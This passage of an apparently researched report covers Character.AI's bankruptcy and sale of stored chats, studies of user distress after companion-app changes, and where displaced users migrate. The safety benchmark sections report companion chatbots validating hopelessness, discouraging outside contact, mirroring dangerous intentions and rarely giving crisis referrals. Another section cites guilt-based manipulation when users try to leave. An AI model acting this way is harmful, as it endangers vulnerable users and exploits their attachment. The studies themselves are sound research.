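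Revenue might still have grown faster without the ban, and showing more advertisements to the remaining users may have offset some lost income. But the company's income is at a record high, so a collapse in income caused by the ban cannot explain any bankruptcy.

Character.AI's costs were the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's reading of the declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026, or about $7 million and $2.5 million a month. Computing alone cost more a month than the company earned in its best month. The company had already cut this expense from $13.8 million a month in 2024, partly by training openly available models further instead of building its own. These savings make it more likely that it replaced models users liked, as it did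 with PipSqueak 2, to reduce costs.

The company told the court that legal costs also contributed. Their exact size is unclear, but one can estimate an upper limit. In August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on revenue of $5.3 million, so it was spending about $13 million to $14 million. Computing and staff made up about $9.5 million of that, leaving $4 million to $5 million for everything else, including marketing and lawyers. Even if all of that remainder had been legal costs, Character.AI would still have lost about $4 million a month without them. Koebler (2026) likewise says in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the business would have been unsustainable without its legal problems.

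The lawsuits also hurt Character.AI beyond its legal bills. Rijo reports that they and the regulators scared away investors, on whom a company with such losses depends. Bot Mutiny says many employees left because they doubted the company would survive. Larger competitors were better able to bear losses. But this harm came from accusations about how the product had treated children, many of them made before the ban, so it is better attributed to weak safeguards than to the addition of strong ones.

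### The sale and the stored chats

On 2 December 2026 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the bankruptcy auction for its platform, offering more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash portion was $24.7 million and that the sale included 21 million user accounts. Disney won a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

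The buyer would get the brand, the AI models and the users' chat histories. Character.AI says that it isn't selling data to a data broker, and that it is transferring the chats so that people can continue with the same characters. For an adult attached to a character, this is much better than a shutdown, but a company they have never dealt with would hold everything they told that character. Users can export their data or delete their accounts before the sale.

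Users may not have to agree to the transfer of their chats. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) describes the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, when its bid was $10 million. The contract required a court order that allowed the chats to move without anyone's further consent and protected the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the platform. Character.AI's promises in the contract about age assurance and minors were to expire when the sale closed.

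The buyer did not itself commit in that contract to any safety or privacy rules after the sale. Character.AI's December announcement describes the buyer as committed to high standards, which is weaker than an enforceable duty. Unless the final order or state law requires the ban on open-ended chat for minors, the buyer could in principle relax it.

State officials have tried to prevent this. On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any sale, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). They want effective age checks and the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also want to stop a buyer from training models on chats in ways users did not agree to. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to advise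 it on users' privacy, according to Nguyen's announcement for the Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, has taken the role.

Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. The attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts whose users had declared they were under 18. The company has not announced whether it will delete these accounts, keep them for the remaining lawsuits or do something else with them. Teenagers who want to keep their old conversations would be wise to export them before the sale closes.

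The exclusion also depends on the same age records as the ban. The attorneys general warned that the company may have filed some children's data as adult data. If so, the buyer will receive those children's chats with everyone else's, and the mistake will then be harder to correct. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

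## What the changes do to attached users

Protests and forum posts show that some people suffer when a company changes their companion, but not how many or how badly. Two groups have tried to measure this. De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika users around the time Replika removed erotic roleplay (ERP) in February 2023, and ran experiments on imagined updates. Do and colleagues compared changes across many platforms. Both groups found more distress after a change, but neither followed the same people over time, so what the distress means is still disputed.

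### How attached Replika users are

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) begins with a survey of 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit. Each person rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a favourite app and their Replika. They rated how satisfied they were with each relationship and how far they could count on it when things went wrong. They also showed how close they felt by choosing from seven pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. On all three measures, Replika scored higher than a close friend and every other relationship except a close family member.

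These were unusual people, and 72% of them paid for a monthly subscription. The researchers suspected that they were more reclusive than average, because they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a similar survey in which ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. The result for Replika therefore applies to people who seek out a companion and join a forum about it.

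The researchers then asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed, including their Replika, a favourite app, a favourite brand, a car and a pet. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn each one and how disappointed they would be. Expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a brand. Replika also scored higher than the app and the car.

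Expected disappointment, by contrast, was about 75 for both Replika and the favourite app. The two measures would probably have risen and fallen together if users had simply been calling their annoyance "mourning", so the difference suggests that they expected to lose something more like a relationship. However, people are often poor at predicting how much a loss will hurt, and Replika's chief executive had helped to recruit the sample through the company's official channels.

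### Replika's forums before and after the removal

Luka's removal of ERP let the researchers study reactions to a real change. They collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums with "replika" in their names, written by 3,784 users in January and February 2023. Posts rose from about 93 a day before 3 February to 374 a day afterwards. Software sorted the posts by tone. Positive and negative posts were about equally common before the change, but afterwards there were 141 negative posts a day and 60 positive ones.

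The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points after the removal. It barely changed over the same dates in 2022 and fell slightly around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor the mere fact of an update is likely to explain the rise. For nearly a month, the share was higher than before the removal on almost every day.

To look for signs of worsening mental health, the researchers searched for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Posts containing them rose from four to 63, or from about one every eight days to more than two a day. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, though the starting count was only four posts. The share understates the growth in the number of such posts because the total number of posts had quadrupled.

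Some of those posts may have come from people who were already struggling but had not posted on the forum before. The researchers compared two sets of posts rather than following the same users over time, so they could not tell how many people had got worse.

Software also mislabels emotions. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness. Sixty linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 to losing the Replika completely. The number of "joyful" posts rose too, but many of these were ironic, nostalgic or about ways around the filter.

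Posts that mentioned a refund rose from three to 321, about five times as many as those with mental health phrases. A large part of the reaction was anger at Luka for withdrawing something people had paid for, which is a fair complaint about the company rather than a symptom of grief.

De Freitas and colleagues later extended this work to 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika's change, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. However, the daily counts in the 2024 paper imply that about 25% of Replika posts were negative before the removal, so the size of the increase depends a good deal on how researchers select and sort the posts.

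About 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, compared with 0.65% of all Replika posts in the earlier analysis. The two analyses did not use identical methods, but the gap suggests that serious distress was concentrated among users who felt they had lost someone.

### Identity discontinuity as the proposed cause

De Freitas and colleagues propose that removing one feature can feel like losing a person because it causes identity discontinuity, meaning that the persona no longer seems to be the same one. They draw on psychological studies, inspired by the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiments, of how people decide whether someone is still the same person. People in these studies gave more weight to moral character and personality than to memories or desires. Studies of families affected by neurodegenerative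 disease found a similar pattern.

After February 2023, a Replika still had the same name and face, but it rejected advances it used to accept. If the theory is right, users would find this more disturbing than a new face or a forgotten fact. In a supplementary experiment, people judged that losing erotic roleplay or becoming cold would disrupt a companion's identity more than losing its facial expressions.

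The main experiment tested whether a colder persona would cause mourning and whether letting users return to the original companion would reduce it. The researchers randomly assigned 320 users of AI companions to imagine one of four updates. In two, the companion thought and acted as before. In the other two, it became cold, lost interest in deep conversation and turned down the user's attempts to spend time together. One update in each pair included the option to return. The table shows average mourning on a 100-point scale.

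| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When the companion turned cold and users could not go back, mourning rose by about 42 points. The option to revert lowered mourning by nearly 12 points, but it was still more than twice as high as among users who had the same option and whose companion had not changed. This may be because users had already experienced the rejection in the story and now knew that the company could cause it again.

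The option to restore the earlier version slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change. A company that adds a "restore" button after a harmless update could therefore worry some users.

The researchers also asked how much the companion still seemed like the same one. Statistically, these answers accounted for nearly all of the extra mourning that coldness caused. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because participants answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page, and someone who felt sad about the scenario might have agreed more strongly with every gloomy statement. The researchers had also planned to test whether the option to revert softened mourning after users perceived a loss of identity. They changed their analysis because the data better fitted a different explanation,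 that the option made users less likely to perceive such a loss at all.

A further experiment, with 302 users, tested whether improving a companion could also hurt users. Some participants imagined that their companion had become better at understanding emotions and staying on topic. Others imagined that it could now talk to thousands more users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable. But mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion got better at conversation, and 40 when it loved other users.

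Even the change that only improved the companion's language therefore caused a little mourning. It also made the companion seem noticeably less like the original, scoring 46 points on the identity discontinuity scale, compared with 18 when nothing changed. A company that switches to a model that handles distress better should expect some users to feel a loss, even if the new model is no colder.

All the figures on expected mourning, coldness, reversal and improvement come from imagined scenarios. The Reddit posts concern a real change, but nobody assigned users to it at random, so the evidence for cause and effect is strongest for imagined losses. None of the scenarios gave a protective reason for the change, so the experiments can't show whether people would mourn less if a company explained that it was trying to keep children safe.

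### Thirty changes at 19 platforms

The study of Replika shows what can happen after one badly handled change. To find out whether other changes have similar effects, Do and colleagues compared the 30 changes in their catalogue, which date from February 2023 to May 2026. They compiled it by searching for news of changes to 79 apps, each downloaded at least a million times, and separately searching for services that had already closed.

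They sorted the changes into six types. The table also shows how many of each type were made for safety or regulatory reasons, and how many involved relational discontinuity, meaning the loss or tight restriction of something the relationship depended on.

| Type of change | Number | Safety or regulatory reason | Relational discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, persona or model | 11 | 5 | 11 |
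| Limit on the amount or persistence of interaction | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Limit on what users can say or roleplay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New model behind the same persona | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of one way to reach the service, such as a phone app | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Safety and regulation accounted for 15 changes, commercial or organisational problems for 11, and ordinary product development for five. One change had both a safety and a commercial reason. The same type of change can have very different causes. For example, a company may withdraw a companion because it is dangerous or because the company has run out of money. The maker of Moxie, a robot for children, closed after a funding round collapsed.

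The table shows that at least 11 of the 15 safety changes involved relational discontinuity: every withdrawal, every limit on what users could say and the one feature removal. For users, safeguards are therefore no milder than other changes, even though most of them leave the service running.

The researchers also rated each change on three other risk factors. Nine changes rated high on population vulnerability because they directly affected groups such as children or people with mental health conditions. Twenty rated high on communication deficit because the company had not adequately explained the change in advance, and 22 rated high on transition-support deficit because users received no practical help, such as an export of their chats. All four factors describe the change itself, so a company could assess them before making it.

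### How the model measures a change

Nineteen of the 30 changes had a clear start date and a Reddit forum active enough to analyse. Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, written between 90 days before each change and 14 days after it. They used classifiers to detect whether each one expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and calculated the share that did so each day. They also scored the emotional intensity and tone of language associated with grief.

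They used an interrupted time-series model, which projects the trend before an event forward and measures how far the actual results depart from it. Leaving out random daily variation, the core equation is:

η = αₚ + αₑ + βt + λ·x + D(θ + ψt)

η is the expected level of, say, anxiety on day t, where day 0 is the day of the change. The two α terms give the usual level for that platform and event, and βt continues the earlier trend. The term λ·x adjusts for what was happening on the same day in three forums the change did not affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. If a frightening news story made everyone more anxious, anxiety should have risen in those forums too.

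D is 0 before the change and 1 from day 0 onwards, so the terms in brackets apply only from then on. θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in the daily trend. For example, if θ were 0.10 and ψ were −0.01, the jump would shrink by half in five days and disappear in ten.

A second equation explains why the jump is larger for some changes than for others:

θ = θ₀ + γ·s + ε

The average jump is θ₀, and s records whether each of the four risk factors was high or low for that change. Each γ is the difference one factor makes when the others stay the same, and ε is the remaining variation specific to the event. The researchers fitted all 19 events together so that the estimate for a forum with few posts would draw partly on data from the other events and be less erratic.

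### What happened after the changes

The model measures the five kinds of distress in odds, meaning the number of posts that express a given kind divided by the number that don't. When few posts express it, a percentage rise in the odds is almost the same as a percentage rise in the share of posts that do. If 10 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the number to about 11.

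The table gives the researchers' estimates for an average change and the additional difference when a change involved relational discontinuity. Brackets show 95% intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model. A dash means the researchers did not find a sufficiently reliable effect.

| Expression | Immediate rise in odds after an average change | Extra rise with relational discontinuity |
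|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% (0.3% to 21%) | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% (−1% to 25%) | 45.6% (10% to 91%) |
| Stress | 5.8% (0.2% to 12%) | 12.3% (−1% to 28%) |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% (3% to 77%) |
| Depression | – | 9.7% (−1% to 21%) |

Several intervals include zero, but Do and colleagues kept these results because their test instead limits the expected share of effects with the wrong sign to 5%. This is a reasonable way to choose among many estimates, but it makes the direction of an effect more trustworthy than its size. For example, suicidal expression probably rose after an average change, but the true effect could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate.

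The 45.6% is the difference between changes that disrupted relationships and the other changes, not the rise after a disruptive change. If the 19 events had the same mix as the full 30, the model would imply that the odds of suicidal expression rose about 23% after changes that disrupted relationships and fell about 15% after the rest. The implied fall more likely reflects the imprecision of estimates based on 19 events, since there is no obvious reason why losing a phone app, for example, would reduce suicidal expression on a forum.

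Even so, relational discontinuity was the most consistent of the four factors, and its effect on suicidal expression is one of the clearest in the study. It also fits the theory that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Oddly, the language of grief was both more intense and more positive in tone after changes that disrupted relationships. Affectionate memories might explain the positive tone, since the "joyful" posts after Replika's change included many of them.

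Without practical help, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49% and the odds of depression by a further 8%. Poor communication had no reliable immediate effect, but depression then increased by about 1.4% a day compared with changes that companies had announced properly. The researchers found no reliable effect of how vulnerable the user population was, but with so few events, this doesn't show that children cope as well as adults.

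#### Whether the distress fades

Some of the distress faded quickly. After an average change, the odds of stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, a rate that would cancel the initial rise in about 15 days. Anxiety, depression and stress all fell faster after changes that broke the continuity of users' relationships with their companions. The extra rise in depression after those changes would disappear in about a week.

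The researchers did not find a reliable decline in suicidal expression within the 14 days. It may have declined too slowly or unevenly for the statistical model to detect, but the general fading of other reactions is not evidence that this most dangerous one faded too.

A calmer forum can also mean that the unhappiest people have left. Do and colleagues mention that users may have adapted, disengaged or moved to another service as possible explanations for the calm, but the model cannot distinguish between them. Replika's forums stayed unusually negative for almost a month, so a two-week window is probably too short for the largest disruptions.

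#### Limits of the comparison

The catalogue leaves out most changes that provoked no visible backlash, so the averages mainly describe changes that people complained about. The 11.5% rise in suicidal expression is therefore not a good estimate of what happens when a company quietly improves a filter.

The posts also can't establish a diagnosis. The researchers reused classifiers from earlier studies, which were trained on forums about problems such as anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts and were right about 90% of the time in earlier tests. They classify a post by its words and short phrases. Someone who writes "I can't go on without her" after losing a companion may be in danger or may be exaggerating, and a sudden increase in talk about loss could make both kinds of post more common. The start dates are uncertain too, because some companies introduced a change gradually or announced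 it weeks before.

The model's most important gap for decisions about safeguards is that it leaves out why a company made the change. The researchers recorded the reasons but did not test whether safety changes caused more or less distress than commercial ones. Users might accept a loss more easily if it protects children, or resent it more if they feel accused of something, but these results provide no evidence for either possibility.

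### Harm from the change or evidence of dependence

If a company removes an affectionate persona and some users become desperate, critics will say the change hurt those users. The company could reply that people who become desperate without a chatbot had already become dangerously dependent on it, so it was right to remove the persona.

Both sides can cite the finding that these users are deeply attached. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them vulnerable to what the company does. On this view, grief is a normal response to losing a source of comfort. Replika users expected to mourn a pet even more than their AI companion, and few people would take grief for a pet as proof that the owner was better off without it.

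*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Removing such support could harm users. De Freitas also argues that abrupt updates can make an attachment unhealthy, because people become anxious and seek constant reassurance when a source of support is unreliable.

The argument from dependence also has some experimental support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Sadness at the end of conversations increased by about two percentage points a week on average, and faster when the AI sought a relationship more strongly. Distress at separation therefore comes partly from design and exposure, not only from the loneliness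 people bring with them. An audit cited by De Freitas found that all five companion platforms it examined used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as appeals to guilt about abandoning the companion.

Long-term use may carry its own risks. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study based on social media posts and users' own reports. According to Do and colleagues' summary, users reported emotional support, but several kinds of distress also became more common in their posts. If that effect is real, keeping a companion unchanged also does some harm.

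Sadness at losing a companion is weak evidence of clinical dependence. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions. It found that users commonly described separation distress, depressive symptoms and grief, but that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on companions as a clinical disorder. A separate review of 12 studies, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, also found that research has not shown either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. This counts against De Freitas's argument that users show all the established signs of attachment.

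Treating users' distress as a symptom can make matters worse. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small study of online discussions, describes users who found GPT-5 condescending because it seemed to treat their emotions as an illness. A company that answers their complaints by calling them dependent would offend them in the same way.

The argument from dependence also applies only to safeguards meant to reduce dependence. OpenAI's training against emotional reliance is one such safeguard, and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors partly is too. Luka removed ERP under pressure over children's access to sexual content. The grief of paying adults was a side effect on people the change was not mainly meant to protect, so it can't show that the removal was justified.

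A company may both make users dependent on its product and hurt them by changing it suddenly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats users' vulnerability to such changes as a harmful trait of the product, which would make the company responsible for both the dependence and the loss. The most dependent users would probably suffer most from the change, but they might also benefit most in the end.

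*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of five companion forums on Reddit, gives another reason why the size of a reaction is a poor measure of dependence. It found that users' experience of a loss depended partly on who they thought had caused it and whether they believed it was final. Many saw the companion as separate from the company's technology. Two equally attached people could therefore react very differently if one hoped to get the companion back and the other thought it was gone for good.

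#### What data would separate the explanations

Researchers would need to measure dependence before a change rather than infer it from users' reactions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) offers one possible method, which is to look in transcripts for signs of overreliance, such as a user letting the AI decide whether their feelings are justified. Distress about the attachment itself appeared in only two of about 72 transcripts that showed emotional overreliance. Users can therefore be dependent without visible distress, and forum posts from grieving users may leave out many dependent users.

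The researchers would then need to follow the same people for months, compare them with similar users whose companion had not changed, and measure loneliness, contact with other people and need for crisis care, as well as sadness about the companion. If users were still doing worse than the comparison group after several months, and those who had not been dependent suffered too, the change itself would be the likely cause. If the dependent users had a bad few weeks and then did better than the comparison group, there would be good reason to believe the safeguard had helped them.

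In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break increased time spent with others and slightly reduced loneliness. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people had started using AI again. But 84% of participants mainly used AI for productivity, and all of them had agreed to the break. Someone who loses an AI partner without warning may react quite differently.

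Companies could run a fairer test by introducing a non-urgent safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart. If a safeguard is urgent but has an age limit, researchers could compare users just below and just above the limit. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, 17-year-olds lost access while users who had just turned 18 could keep it, though the two groups were otherwise much alike. Some 17-year-olds will have passed as adults, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller than it was. Comparing the groups' well-being over the following year would still be better evidence of the ban's effects than forum posts, but it would require the company's records and the users' consent.

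## Where users go and how safe the alternatives are

Some users move to another service after a companion product changes. Developers recruit people who have lost access elsewhere, and users describe rebuilding their old companions on new sites. When a companion's forum calms down after a change, some of its unhappiest members may therefore have moved to another service. Neither the interviews nor the traffic and survey data give the share of displaced users who moved, quit or stayed. Whether a safeguard reduces harm overall depends on those shares and on how safe the new services are.

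### Developers who recruit displaced users

After Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, teenagers on Reddit begged for alternatives, and small developers saw a chance to attract them. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay sites and interviewed four people who had built one. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said the site's core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old.

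Alternative sites can recruit users at little cost. Noé Campo built Seewa AI alone in Paris in three weeks and promotes it on Discord and Reddit, where he works from a list of more than 40 pages. Minh Luong, a developer in London, found the first 10,000 users of OpenCharacter by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Luong said users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately" and that the site, which has since been sold, now has 100,000 users.

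Seewa AI and OpenCharacter are small compared with the services people were leaving. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users when the Bureau spoke to Campo. The 100,000 users reported by OpenCharacter's founder include an unknown number of adults and newcomers. Even if all of them were minors from Character.AI, they would be only 5% of the roughly 2 million minors who used it before the ban. Autonomy estimated in December 2025 that English-language companion apps had 68 million monthly users worldwide. The interviews are therefore good evidence of recruitment, but not evidence that any one of these sites took in a large share of the displaced users.

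Users also move to other platforms without being recruited. In a study summarised by Do and colleagues, Banks collected written answers from 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time its developer shut it down. Many compared the loss to a death, and users often tried to preserve the relationship by recreating the companion elsewhere.

Users can try to recreate a companion on a new service by copying over its name, description and most important memories. The old service's filters and crisis messages do not transfer, so a companion that seems much the same to its user may have quite different safeguards.

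However, Soulmate's users could not stay, so more of them probably moved than would after a new filter or time limit. People who answer a researcher's questions about losing a companion are also likely to be more attached than most users. AI Dungeon's players could stay or leave in 2021, and thousands joined its rival NovelAI within days, but that count, like OpenCharacter's, includes only arrivals and leaves out everyone who stayed or gave up.

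### Traffic before and after November 2025

The Bureau reports that companion platforms receive as many as 90 million visits a month from Britain. This figure is based on work by Qian and colleagues, who estimate 46 million to 91 million monthly visits to 110 platforms, mostly for companion use of general assistants such as ChatGPT. They attribute 5.2 million visits to romantic and sexual sites and say that this is 44% of the market, which is possible only if they exclude general assistants. In that case, dedicated companion sites would receive about 12 million British visits a month.

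Those figures date from January to March 2025, so they are a baseline and can't measure migration after the ban. British visits to sites that mix friendship, romance and other uses were already growing by about 25% a month, so a site of this kind might have grown in 2026 even if no users had moved there from Character.AI.

Similarweb (2025), a web analytics company, estimates that Character.AI's website received 191.3 million visits in December 2025, the first full month after the ban's deadline. That is slightly more than the 184 million a month reported around the time of the ban. The site's rank among the world's most visited sites hardly changed, from 197th in November to 201st, and the average visit became only 21 seconds shorter.

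A mass departure of minors should have visibly reduced Character.AI's traffic. Sherwood News reported that the site's younger users visited 26 times a month on average. At that rate, 2 million minors would make 52 million visits a month, more than a quarter of the total. This is an upper limit, because many teenagers use the phone app instead and the "younger users" may include young adults. Still, traffic did not fall, which suggests that many minors were still on the site in December. The company may not have cut them off yet, or they may have switched to Stories or passed as adults. School holidays may also have hidden some departures.

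PolyBuzz, a rival character site, rose from 1,111th in the world in November to 870th in December, according to Similarweb, which put its November visits at 33.6 million. Rank does not translate exactly into visits, but if visits are inversely proportional to rank, which fits the figures for these two sites well, PolyBuzz had about 9 million more visits in December than in November. Displaced teenagers could easily account for some of that increase, but holidays, advertising and existing growth could explain the rest, or all of it.

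The later fall in Character.AI's monthly users suggests that many people left eventually, but not where they went.

Surveys and forum posts are not much more help in showing where users go. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, analysed posts about young people's use of AI companions from parenting and teenage forums on Reddit. Of the 996 posts on the teenage forums that named a product, 62% named Character.AI and 28% ChatGPT. Only 2.6% named Janitor AI and 2% PolyBuzz. The researchers pooled posts from January 2023 to July 2026, so three years of earlier posts would mostly hide any shift after the ban.

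ChatGPT's large share suggests that some displaced teenagers turned to an assistant they already had. Monitoring small companion sites would not reveal this shift. Parents, by contrast, named PolyBuzz in 7 of 62 posts, typically after finding it on a child's phone, so teenagers may use some services more than they mention them in public.

Migration could also be spread too thinly to detect. In *Beyond Her*, a 2026 study of roleplay companions, Character.AI accounted for 33.1% of reported use, Chai for 7.9%, and a catch-all category of other services for 38.6%. If a few thousand people moved to each of dozens of such services, no single site's traffic would change enough to attract attention.

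The shares of users who switch apps, quit or stay after a safety change are hard to measure because no company has data on both the service a user leaves and the one they join. Character.AI can see that an account is inactive but not whether its owner has switched to a competitor, and the competitor can't distinguish former Character.AI users from people new to companion apps. Researchers would need a panel of people, including teenagers with the required consent, who agreed beforehand to share which apps and sites they use. They could then follow the same people through a change and count how many switched, quit or stayed.

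### How the better-known services compare

Tests of the larger services suggest that moving can make users considerably less safe or considerably safer, depending on where they go. Wei and colleagues benchmarked character platforms and tested ten general-purpose models for comparison. On each platform, they picked 100 popular characters and 100 others at random, and divided the full set of questions among the characters in each group. They asked each question in a new chat, and a separate model judged whether the answer was safe.

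The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for the general models. Joyland was the worst, at about 80%, and LoveScape the best, at just under 39%. Character.AI was the third safest, followed by PolyBuzz, while Talkie, Janitor AI, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI were less safe than both. A user who left Character.AI for another of these platforms would therefore probably have moved to a less safe one.

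Character.AI's rate of unsafe answers must have been at least as high as LoveScape's, so even Joyland's rate was at most about twice Character.AI's. A user who moved to a general assistant would have received unsafe answers less than half as often.

The test has little to do with companionship. It consists of separate questions on matters such as fraud, security threats and illegal activities, whereas a companion can do harm over months of agreeable replies. Wei and colleagues also collected their data before the ban took effect, and Character.AI has changed its models since. Two of their other findings matter more for teenagers. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content still failed 46% of the questions about it. On 13 of the 16 platforms, the popular characters were less safe than the random ones, so a newcomer who starts with the most popular characters is likely to meet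 some of the least safe.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a situation much closer to the danger behind the lawsuits. In mid-2026, they ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each with six products. A language model played six people in distress, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or already planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked for harmful behaviour by the chatbot, such as agreeing that things were hopeless or discouraging the user from turning to other people.

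| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

When the simulated user had thoughts of suicide but no plan, the companion apps provided crisis referrals far less often than the general assistants (5.4% compared with 82.9%). The companion apps' responses became more harmful when the user began to plan. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful instances per conversation, and the average for Character.AI's best friend character rose from about 11 to 21. GPT-5.5 improved at the same point, and its share of seriously harmful conversations fell from 23.3% to 10%.

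The comparison between products is more reliable than the exact percentages. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they did not check the judge's marks on individual conversations. The judge was an OpenAI model, and one of the models it marked was also from OpenAI. The simulated users spoke as people in Singapore do, which some products may handle better than others. But these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 60 percentage points or more.

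*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Character.AI with nine invented users in 25 scenarios and rated 35.7% of its responses harmful. Harm was most frequent when the chatbot supported or mirrored a user who intended to do something dangerous. Warmth was often the problem, so it may be hard to make a companion safer without making it cold.

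In these results, Character.AI was itself dangerous for someone in crisis, so a teenager who had to leave it and turned to GPT-5.5 may well have been safer, even allowing for Common Sense Media's criticism of ChatGPT for Teens. Grok would have been no better than Character.AI, despite being a general assistant. A minor who stayed on Character.AI by passing as an adult would presumably have used the version that Liao and colleagues tested.

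Both comparisons may make general assistants look safer than they are for users who want an old companion back. The researchers tested the assistants without a persona, but these users will give them one, and roleplay can weaken a model's safeguards.

### The sites nobody has scored

Neither benchmark includes Seewa AI, HereHaven or OpenCharacter. A single score for OpenCharacter would mean little because Luong let users connect models of their choice, including some whose safety training had been removed. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau that some users form communities to build chatbots with no safeguards.

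On the small sites, the Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Many sites only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. Luong described most of OpenCharacter's chats as romantic or sexual and its users as "on the younger side". The site did not collect users' ages, so the developer could not know how many were children.

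These services can also expose users' private conversations, a danger that testing a chatbot's answers would not detect. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion, but Campo could open any conversation and showed the Bureau how. Users had also uploaded photos, and the site's software had tagged about a third of them as intimate. Luong, too, had read many OpenCharacter chats and called them "quite disturbing".

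Secrets are not necessarily safe with a large company either. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) raised the same worry about millions of private conversations at Character.AI. A court and 40 attorneys general are watching the transfer there, whereas Luong sold OpenCharacter to an unnamed buyer.

Small sites also have strong reasons to keep people talking. Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day, then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. If a user goes quiet for several days, it sends an automated email that picks up the last conversation, which is hard to ignore for someone trying to give up a companion. For example, the email may say that the companion misses them and ask about their boss.

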